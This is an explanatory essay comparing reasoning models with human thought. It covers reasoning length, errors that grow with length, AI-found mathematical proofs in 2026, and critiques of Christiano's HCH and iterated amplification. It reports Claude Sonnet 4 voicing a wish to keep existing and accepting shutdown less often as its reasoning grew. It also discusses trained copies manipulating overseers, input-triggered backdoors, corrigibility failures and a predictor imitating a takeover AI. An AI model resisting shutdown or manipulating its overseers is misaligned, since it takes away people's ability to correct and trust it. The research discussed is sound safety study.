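Earlier work that Hu and Wang cite is better evidence for the role of training. Models trained to copy the reasoning of an RLVR-trained model matched people's response times much less closely (0.34 compared with 0.64). They had learned to write long chains of thought but were worse at making them longer for problems that people find harder.

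The match extends to some other tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it when people and models chose between possible explanations, even after adjusting for question length, which matters because longer questions take people longer to read. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for dilemmas about which online posts to remove. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items built from invented words, found no general match.

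Even where the match holds, people and models may spend their extra time differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT team's data on the coloured grids, including 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer chains of thought when they failed.

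This is probably because people often give up. In the fastest quarter of their failed attempts, they typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models that were making no progress tended to keep writing. This is a real difference in behaviour that the correlations don't show, but the evidence comes from one attempt per model at each puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models instead of repeated attempts by the same one. The contrast was similar on a test of intuitive reasoning and less clear on a test of reasoning about relations.

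### Failures that grow with length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. In one method, they told the model how much to think or set its effort level. In the other, they let the model decide how much to think, took five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Only the first method tests the effect of giving a model more inference compute.

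They report five kinds of failure:

- Claude models became distracted by irrelevant information. Asked how many fruits there are when "you have an apple and an orange", Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning and some irrelevant probabilities in the question, its accuracy fell to about 85–90%.
- OpenAI's reasoning models resisted such distractions but were misled by familiar wording. If a trivial question resembled the birthday paradox, a famous puzzle about shared birthdays, o3 tended to apply the complicated solution.
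- Several models moved from sensible assumptions to weaker ones. When predicting students' grades, Claude Opus 4 began by relying mostly on hours of study, the best predictor, and then gave more weight to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this.
- All the models had trouble keeping track of long logic puzzles. Their longest responses tested too many possibilities and kept doubting earlier conclusions.
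- Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed a wish to continue existing.

Longer reasoning doesn't always cause such failures. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high, and o3 improved with effort when the distractions were computer code. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 got worse under both methods, but the decline was stronger and more consistent across models when the models chose how long to reason, so confusion may have caused some of these long responses. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that effort made no significant difference on simpler tests of reasoning about other people's minds, although slow thinking hurt performance on complex ones.

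The wish to continue existing has attracted the most attention because it bears on safety. The test included questions such as how a model would feel about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

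Gema and colleagues discussed this test because it had the clearest trend of the 15 safety-related tests. Results on most of the others were flat or erratic. With so many combinations of tests and models, a few trends could arise by chance. Claude also often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated.

This change probably did not move Claude away from human behaviour. Most people would object to being permanently switched off, and human writing contains many such objections. Without reasoning, Claude usually said that it had no sense of self-preservation, which is much more like a trained assistant than a person. Its longer answers used increasingly emotional language about its own existence. More reasoning may have weakened the trained reply and led Claude to draw more on human writing, which would have made its answers both more human and more worrying.

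### Less consistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing a wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is just unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a question has two options and we score the answers by squared error. A model that always picks the wrong option has an incoherence of 0. A model that picks it half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, and one that picks it 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, because its rare errors are departures from its usual answer.

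A model can be highly incoherent and still resemble people. If people disagree about a question, a model that matches the population exactly will vary its answers too, so it will look inconsistent if judged as one person. Hägele and colleagues didn't measure how consistently people answer the same questions, so their results describe the kind of errors models make but don't show how much models differ from people.

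Researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. Errors were less consistent on questions that drew longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then split the responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were clearly less consistent in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

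Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence on the science questions for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, and accuracy improved. The paper's headline finding that models become more incoherent "the longer" they reason therefore applies to responses that happened to run long, not to deliberate increases in inference compute. Averaging E answers also reduced incoherence, because it divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged.

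## Do the AI proofs of 2026 lie outside human mathematics?

In 2026, AI models proved results that mathematicians had been trying to reach for decades. These results are outside human behaviour in the sense that nobody had reached them before, but the reasoning may not be, because a new proof can consist of steps that any specialist would recognise. The clearest evidence about the reasoning comes from a disproof of the unit distance conjecture that an internal OpenAI model found in May. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the disproof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) also gives their views on why people had missed it.

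### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we mark n points on a flat sheet. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, but other arrangements can give more.

His own improvement kept the grid but used a longer distance. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point has 32 others at distance √1105, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², for example) and each way gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives nearly 16n pairs at unit distance.

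1105 works well because it equals 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Every extra prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. The best compromise gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement. The OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs.

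The model's construction generalises the grid. If we write each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, we can multiply points as well as add them. In this number system, the useful primes split into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between the two factors doubles the number of neighbours. Larger systems of the same sort belong to number fields. The degree of a field is the number of whole-number coordinates needed to specify one of its integers, which is 2 for the grid.

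In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors. It can replace f different primes, so larger and larger primes are unnecessary. A region of fixed size then contains roughly B^f points with roughly u^f neighbours each, where B and u are constants greater than 1. Since n = B^f, each point has about n^(ln u / ln B) neighbours, a fixed power of n.

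In most sequences of fields, other quantities grow fast enough to cancel this gain, but an existing theorem by Golod and Shafarevich shows that in some sequences they don't. The exponent in the simplified proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

### Why people missed it

Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online list of Erdős's problems, names four conditions that a human solver would have had to meet:

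1. spending significant time on this problem at all;
2. seriously trying to disprove it, although Erdős often said he believed it;
3. thinking it worthwhile to explore other number fields at length;
4. knowing enough about those fields to see that existing theory could finish the job.

None of these conditions is strange for a mathematician, but the combination is rare. If one specialist in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom writes that AI often gets its most surprising results by applying "superhuman levels of patience" and very wide technical knowledge to paths that a person might dismiss.

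Even somebody who met the first three conditions could easily have given up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. Will Sawin shows that this gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid whichever field we choose, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

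Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together a month earlier, for about as long as they spent studying the model's solution. Nobody can test this, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were.

The model's chain of thought also seems familiar. Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. One passage ends, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

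The mathematicians could also improve the proof. The model had used several primes and had to balance their number against other quantities. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The simplified argument takes a few pages and needs only a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle", which suggests that they understood it better than the model did. But people at OpenAI had already used Codex, the company's coding tool, to polish the explanation in the file the mathematicians worked from.

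### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints are k bits long, an expert without them could try all 2^k possible strings, so Gowers adjusts the measure to 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hints. Ten bits of hints replace about 1,000 attempts, and 40 bits replace about a trillion.

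More surprising hints count for more bits. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers had thought about the problem and never considered disproving it. If experts gave a counterexample a 5% chance, the hint would count for log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. In effect, the measure is how improbable the right steps are for an expert, with k bits corresponding to a probability of 1 in 2^k.

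Gowers imagines giving an expert hints towards the proof for the unit distance problem. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second leads the expert to generalise the grid. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. More hints might be needed, but Gowers guesses that they would be fairly short in total, because much of the proof was already in the literature. He thinks an expert would need quite a bit more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of the number of distinct distances among n points. He calls all this wild speculation.

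The number of hints matters because blind search can replace only short ones. A company could afford the million or so attempts needed to replace 20 missing bits. Replacing 60 bits would take about 10^18 attempts, so a model that found such a proof would need good judgement about where to look. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints less efficiently than people do, but he adds that each step could rest on much more thinking than the model wrote down.

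At first Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a computer reaching by trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, he expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### From single prompts to 10,000 agents

The next well-known result, in July, was also a counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture states that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anthropic's model Fable helped find such a map in three dimensions that no polynomial map can undo. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly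 unlikely to be found by brute force. People can therefore follow the result easily, but brute force probably doesn't explain how the model found it.

In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work.

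So much computation need not lead to ideas foreign to human mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released closely related results at the same time, also with significant help from AI. Tao (2026) describes their work as an extension of an approach by two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach is to repeatedly add small, rapid ripples to a flow, whose slower parts amplify the ripples until they take over. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone.

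OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), so Gowers's reason for relief in May no longer held by October.

These results took surprisingly little computation, on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute each. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens and between $100 and $1,000. At three quarters of a word per token, a mathematician who wrote 1,000 words of notes a day would need between 2 and 41 years to write as much, which is a lot of thinking for one problem but at most about a working lifetime.

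The average excludes failed attempts. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results, a success rate of 9%, and about a tenth of those results are neither full solutions nor special cases. If failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of compute per result. In August the company had reported ten other results at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

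Some of the October proofs fit Bloom's account well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He recognises it in the solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and calls both solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians already used the trick, but few would have thought of using it in both places.

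The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had ruled out zeros in even a strip of fixed width next to real part 1, but the October proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

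According to Leech and colleagues, the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average probably doesn't apply. People soon began to understand the proof, which also rules out Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of hypothetical zero. Within two weeks, Tao had posted a sketch of why these zeros don't exist, which he links to in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026).

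### Foreign ideas or bad writing?

The strongest claim that an AI proof is foreign to human mathematics concerns the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, it states that it is computationally hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing down a value so that a few random checks reveal whether the encoding is valid.

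Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, texted her first reactions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, on the night of the release. In the texts, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a "crazy recursive construction". It used neither of the two codes she named as familiar, and she called it "alien craziness". If she is right, an expert might need a long hint to find the construction.

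But Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help, which is a separate problem. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and important claims were scattered throughout. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it combined claims from all over the paper into a reasonable answer. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

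Human researchers also constructed a new code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers hurried to publish a related result first. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, by constructing a new error-correcting code. People working on the problem were therefore already moving in a similar general direction, though they might not have found the model's code.

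Many mathematicians blame the difficulty of the October papers on poor writing. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said he would have binned it as a journal editor. The optimisation researcher Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that authors have a duty to say which steps are new and where the others come from, and that OpenAI failed to do so. Journals routinely send back human papers with the same faults.

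Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, finds that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only "in a turn of phrase", which seems to be a characteristic fault of AI writing. It makes a proof slow to read even when every idea in it is familiar. The unit distance proof was much easier to follow, but people had helped to polish it. A proof that is hard to read is therefore only weak evidence of ideas foreign to human mathematics.

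### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. There was no accompanying paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

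The next day, experts confirmed that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. None of these checks required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true.

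The proof's length exaggerates how complicated the argument has to be. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge was joking when he first said it was more than 250,000. Alpöge had given up on producing anything readable, made the Lean version as long as he liked, and thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. At 20 pages a day, 60,000 pages would take more than eight years to read. Human mathematics also has proofs that hardly anyone has read in full, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred people wrote in more than 10,000 pages.

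The proof's content, as far as it is known, sounds more familiar than its size. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. According to Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge set the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of "theta lifts", an established way of carrying certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. But a proof can combine known tools in a way that no person would think of. Until somebody extracts the main argument, nobody can say how many hints an expert would have needed to find it.

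Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to AlphaGo's move 37. However, Go players could see that move and try it themselves, and mathematicians can't yet do the same with this proof. The proof is also less readable than typical AI-assisted work. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as the least "digested" of three results announced that day. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof of the first result, which is that an idealised frictionless fluid can reach infinite speeds with no outside force.

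A reader could follow every line of a written proof and still not know the argument that the software checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

### Training, search or selection?

These proofs can't show what extra inference compute does by itself, because the models had also been through reinforcement learning. That training may have already taught a model to keep trying unlikely approaches, or to recognise promising ones. Separating the two effects would require giving a base model the same problems, budget and checks. Even a failure would be hard to interpret, because the base model might just need many more attempts. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

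Selection also shaped what the public saw. Daniel Litt observes that people usually choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A 9% success rate on 4,000 problems produces a remarkable collection of proofs, but it doesn't mean the model would solve any particular problem. The amount of human guidance also varied. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis.

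There are also few records of how the models found their proofs. Only ten of the October results came with the prompts and an account of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these accounts reasoning traces, but Leech and colleagues describe them as compressed summaries. A summary might leave out thousands of failed ideas, or the search might have gone almost straight to the answer. Gowers's measure would differ greatly between these two cases, but the finished proof would look the same.

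## Would a large tree of imitated people still behave like people?

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations had been trained with reinforcement learning. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a system that could be even larger but would consist only of imitated people. If each imitated person does what a real person would do, the system might be far more capable than any person and still as trustworthy as one.

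### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and called it the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

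A real version would have to stop somewhere. If each person asks 10 questions and the questioning stops six levels below the top, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people. At ten minutes each, they do about 21 years of non-stop work in total. With four more levels, the tree would contain about 11 billion people, more than are alive today.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give an example of a question that might suit this treatment, which is to decide which of two designs for a city's transport system is better. In a two-level version of their breakdown, the person at the top asks three questions:

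- Which design is more useful? The copy who gets this question asks three more, about the needs each design serves, its capacity and likely use, and its speed and reliability.
- Which costs less? This copy asks four more questions, about disruption and other non-financial costs, construction, maintenance, and how to weigh present costs against future ones.
- What could go wrong with each design? This copy answers alone.

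That takes 11 people, with one at the top, three in the middle and seven at the bottom. Suppose the construction copy finds that design A costs £600 million more to build, and the maintenance copy finds that it saves £20 million a year. The copy asked about future costs recommends counting 30 years of savings at 3% interest. The copy in charge of costs works out that the savings are worth about £390 million today, so A costs about £210 million more overall. The person at the top then decides whether A's better service is worth the extra £210 million.

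Everyone in this example has done something ordinary, and an outsider could understand any of the messages. But the person at the top never saw the figures for individual building projects. In the tree of a million people, nobody would see more than a tiny part of the work, and the final answer could be one no person would have reached in a lifetime.

### Iterated amplification

Such a tree is too large to run for every question, so Christiano proposed training a model to give the tree's answers directly. Developers first train a model to imitate one person working alone. The person then answers questions with the help of ten copies of this model, and the developers train a second model to predict those answers. The person uses ten copies of the second model to produce training answers for a third, and so on. After six of these assisted rounds, the model imitates the tree of 1,111,111 people,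 although no training answer required more than one person and ten calls to a model.

Christiano and colleagues also train a separate model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers, so the real person has to help less often. They compare iterated amplification to the training of later Go programs, where a network learns to predict the moves chosen by a search that uses the network itself. Unlike Go, iterated amplification has no outside score, so the only standard is how the person combines the answers.

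Training also discards the tree and teaches the model to reproduce its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that a trained model will generally not follow the person's steps and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. The argument that every step is human therefore applies only to the answers the model learns from, not to how it reproduces them internally.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items has been repeated many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the system first works out where it is after 16, then where an item starting from there would be after another 16. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. A hand-written program stood in for the person and was called only 6,000 to 24,000 times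 per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that people can break up real questions in the same way.

### Can human parts make an inhuman whole?

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, concedes that the plan has a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces.

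One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections is that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The person inside can't use the system to order the food they like, because they don't know what the messages mean. Similarly, a million kind people can't make a program kind if each of them carries out one step of it without understanding the program.

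Yudkowsky also questions whether such people could do advanced work. If each copy lives for one day, it has time to learn some algebra, but he doesn't see how any number of copies could invent a sophisticated method for training neural networks unless they were unknowingly running a program that understood the subject better than they did.

Christiano replies that he doesn't assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so the task is to combine copies without starting any such optimisation. He accepts that the method fails if the tree can't become more capable without that optimisation. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how far thinking can be divided up, a question experiments could help settle.

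Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later defended HCH as "just a bunch of humans". If developers tell those humans not to run arbitrary programs, he thinks there is a strong case that the tree will be aligned. One reader replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. In a bank run, for example, each customer sensibly withdraws their savings, and together they cause a sound bank to fail.

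HCH should avoid some of these problems, because the copies all work on the same question, while customers in a bank run compete to get their money out. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting incentives. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on conflict, since people can cooperate perfectly on a program that none of them understands.

Hubinger thinks a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. Another commenter pointed out that these two risks can't be judged separately. A tree whose members agree to answer only simple arithmetic questions is perfectly safe, so calling HCH safe means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger agreed this was a good point.

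### How exact do the copies have to be?

Yudkowsky considers exact imitation the most interesting part of the plan, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he thinks copying people exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a famous 19th-century player, would be easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. By the time a system could copy people that well, it would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

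If the copies are inexact, the plan's safety depends on what kind of errors they make. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical. But a copy that merely passes for human in conversation could have any fault that the examiner can't detect.

Comparing a copy with the real person is also a slow way to find rare faults. Suppose a copy behaves exactly like the person except that it does something harmful one time in a million. Each observation of the real person provides about a millionth of a nat of evidence against the copy, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about 7 million observations. If each one requires a day of the person's time, as Yudkowsky assumes, that is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano guesses that a better method would need only a fixed number of observations for each bad copy, though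 he didn't specify one.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible but says his plan doesn't depend on it. A stronger system would check each model's actions for hidden side effects, with some access to the model's internal workings. Developers would also search for situations in which the model might behave badly. If these checks worked, imperfect copies could make plenty of mistakes without pursuing harmful goals. But much of the safety would then come from the checks, and both kinds of check were unsolved research problems.

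### Questions that nobody was recorded answering

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, objects that developers can record people answering only a limited range of questions. The tree generates its own subquestions, and a copy is reliable only if these resemble the recorded ones. This is distribution shift again, but here the system itself produces the unfamiliar questions. Dai doubts that a copy could have enough information about its training data to keep its subquestions within the recorded range.

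According to Christiano, the copy only needs something that leads it back towards questions people handle well, such as a preference for simpler ones. It doesn't need to know what it was trained on. Dai then asks what happens if the copy has to go through unfamiliar questions to reach the simple ones. The artificial tasks don't test this, because Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions to include every likely subquestion.

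Christiano also argues that a model that behaves badly only on certain inputs must be able to recognise them, and that testers might be able to exploit this. This is hard when the model can recognise an input that testers can't produce. His example is a model that kills everyone if it receives an order with the pope's digital signature. Testers can't forge the signature, but they might be able to alter the model's internal state so that it behaves as if the signature were valid.

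### New tasks and new powers

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that alignment always depends on what a system is asked to do and what it can do. For example, a spam filter may be perfectly aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. The plan needs models to keep behaving well as each round brings harder tasks and a wider set of possible policies, but good behaviour in one round doesn't imply good behaviour in the next.

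The person at the top also depends on the copies for information. A copy can lead someone to a conclusion by choosing which true facts to put in a summary, and if all the copies share a bias, they can do this without planning to deceive anyone.

Armstrong's most specific worry is about selection. Suppose the person asks several copies for a plan and stops when one of them offers an appealing one. The next model learns from the accepted plans, so it learns what gets accepted quickly. The effect multiplies with each round, as it does when software selects at every step of a response. If the person picks the most appealing of ten plans each time, a persuasive trick could be up to 10,000 times as common after four rounds. Armstrong expects a few rounds of this to produce models that are very good at manipulating the person.

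Dai defends the plan against Armstrong's more general point. Each copy is supposed to be corrigible, meaning it tries to help the user and keep them in control, whatever its own values are. Corrigibility may be easier to learn than a complete set of human values, and small errors in learning it may do less harm. Dai adds that this advantage "may well be a mirage".

Christiano acknowledges in *Universality and security amplification* that corrigible copies could still form a group that isn't corrigible. One copy might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which behaviour is best according to the answer. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed idea of the user's wishes, even if the user objects. Christiano says that people would need to better understand which kinds of optimisation cause this, and then deliberately avoid them.

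Hubinger's preferred version avoids some of the selection pressure by training each model to match the person's answers. The alternative trains the model to produce answers the person will approve of, which rewards any trick that wins approval. But one of Hubinger's readers worried that pure imitation can't solve many problems unless the people in the tree search for answers they would approve of, which would bring the pressure back.

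### Outvoting the bad copies

Christiano compares a copy's occasional failures to a person having an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn" on one day in a million. In a tree of 1,111,111 such copies, there is a 67% chance that at least one has the urge. If a single bad copy can spoil the final answer, the tree is unreliable even though each copy is very reliable.

His remedy is reliability amplification, which uses several copies for each decision. In the simplest version, three copies vote. If each fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. If a vote of three replaced every copy in the tree, the chance of any decision failing would drop from 67% to about one in 300,000.

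Voting helps only if the copies are already fairly reliable. Suppose ten copies work as a group, a failure by any one of them ruins the group's result, and three such groups take a majority vote. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, each group fails about 1% of the time and the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, less often than a single copy. If each copy fails 1% of the time, each group fails 9.6% of the time and the vote fails 2.6% of the time, more often than a single copy. In the second case, using these voting systems as the copies in a larger system would raise the failure rate further.

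Most questions have no single right answer to vote for. Christiano therefore has three copies discuss the question, each propose an answer, and vote for all the proposals they approve of. The software picks at random among the most popular proposals. This requires the good copies to recognise one another's good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. The method also assumes that a bad copy is no cleverer than the others, because a much cleverer one could win the discussion.

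The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Christiano points out that if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade ten copies too. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of these failures come from inputs that fool every copy. A majority vote of three copies then fails 0.12% of the time, four times as often as if all the failures were independent. Adding more voters can't bring the rate below 0.1%. We should expect copies of one model to share many of their failures because they have the same weights.

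### Splitting up dangerous messages

Christiano proposes security amplification to address these shared failures. He defines an attack as an input that makes a copy stop cooperating, and suggests splitting every message so that each copy receives only a piece too small to contain an attack. For example, if a person behaves badly whenever they read a certain phrase, each copy could receive only one word of it.

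He defines a question's complexity as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to make up questions at random would produce Q. The plan works if the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the tree needs. The tree then splits any larger question into pieces too simple to be attacks.

A piece is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 pieces, a piece has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original, which means that at least 32 equally likely questions could have led to it.

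He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe assuming this of 10^30 questions. Ten people could write about 2 million test questions a year. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by asking random questions, so a year of this work might equal testing 20 million to 2 billion random questions.

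The method has a major drawback, because some human abilities are lost when work is split up. Dai's example is translation. A translator uses a feel for whole sentences that they can't put into words, and in this tree nobody would see a whole sentence. The quality would fall, and eventually the people in the tree might know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano hopes that enough people who can answer only the billion most common questions could still work out anything else, but he treats this as an open question. He later said that this way of splitting up work can't succeed on its own.

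In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders explains that limiting each person to a small set of short questions is meant to stop one corrupted copy from passing an attack on to the others. He adds that a lookup table of prepared answers could replace a person limited in this way, so this version of the tree can't solve any problem that couldn't be solved by consulting such a table repeatedly. The restriction makes the tree safer but less like a group of people, because each member loses most of the context and intuition that people normally use.

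### One researcher, 10,000 years

Christiano says that, if all goes well, HCH is like one human thinking for a very long time. A more direct approach would be to imitate a single researcher thinking for thousands of years. One way is to prompt a language model for an article that a particular researcher will write in 2050. But John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, warns that a good predictor might predict that AI will have taken over by then, and output what that AI would write under the researcher's name.

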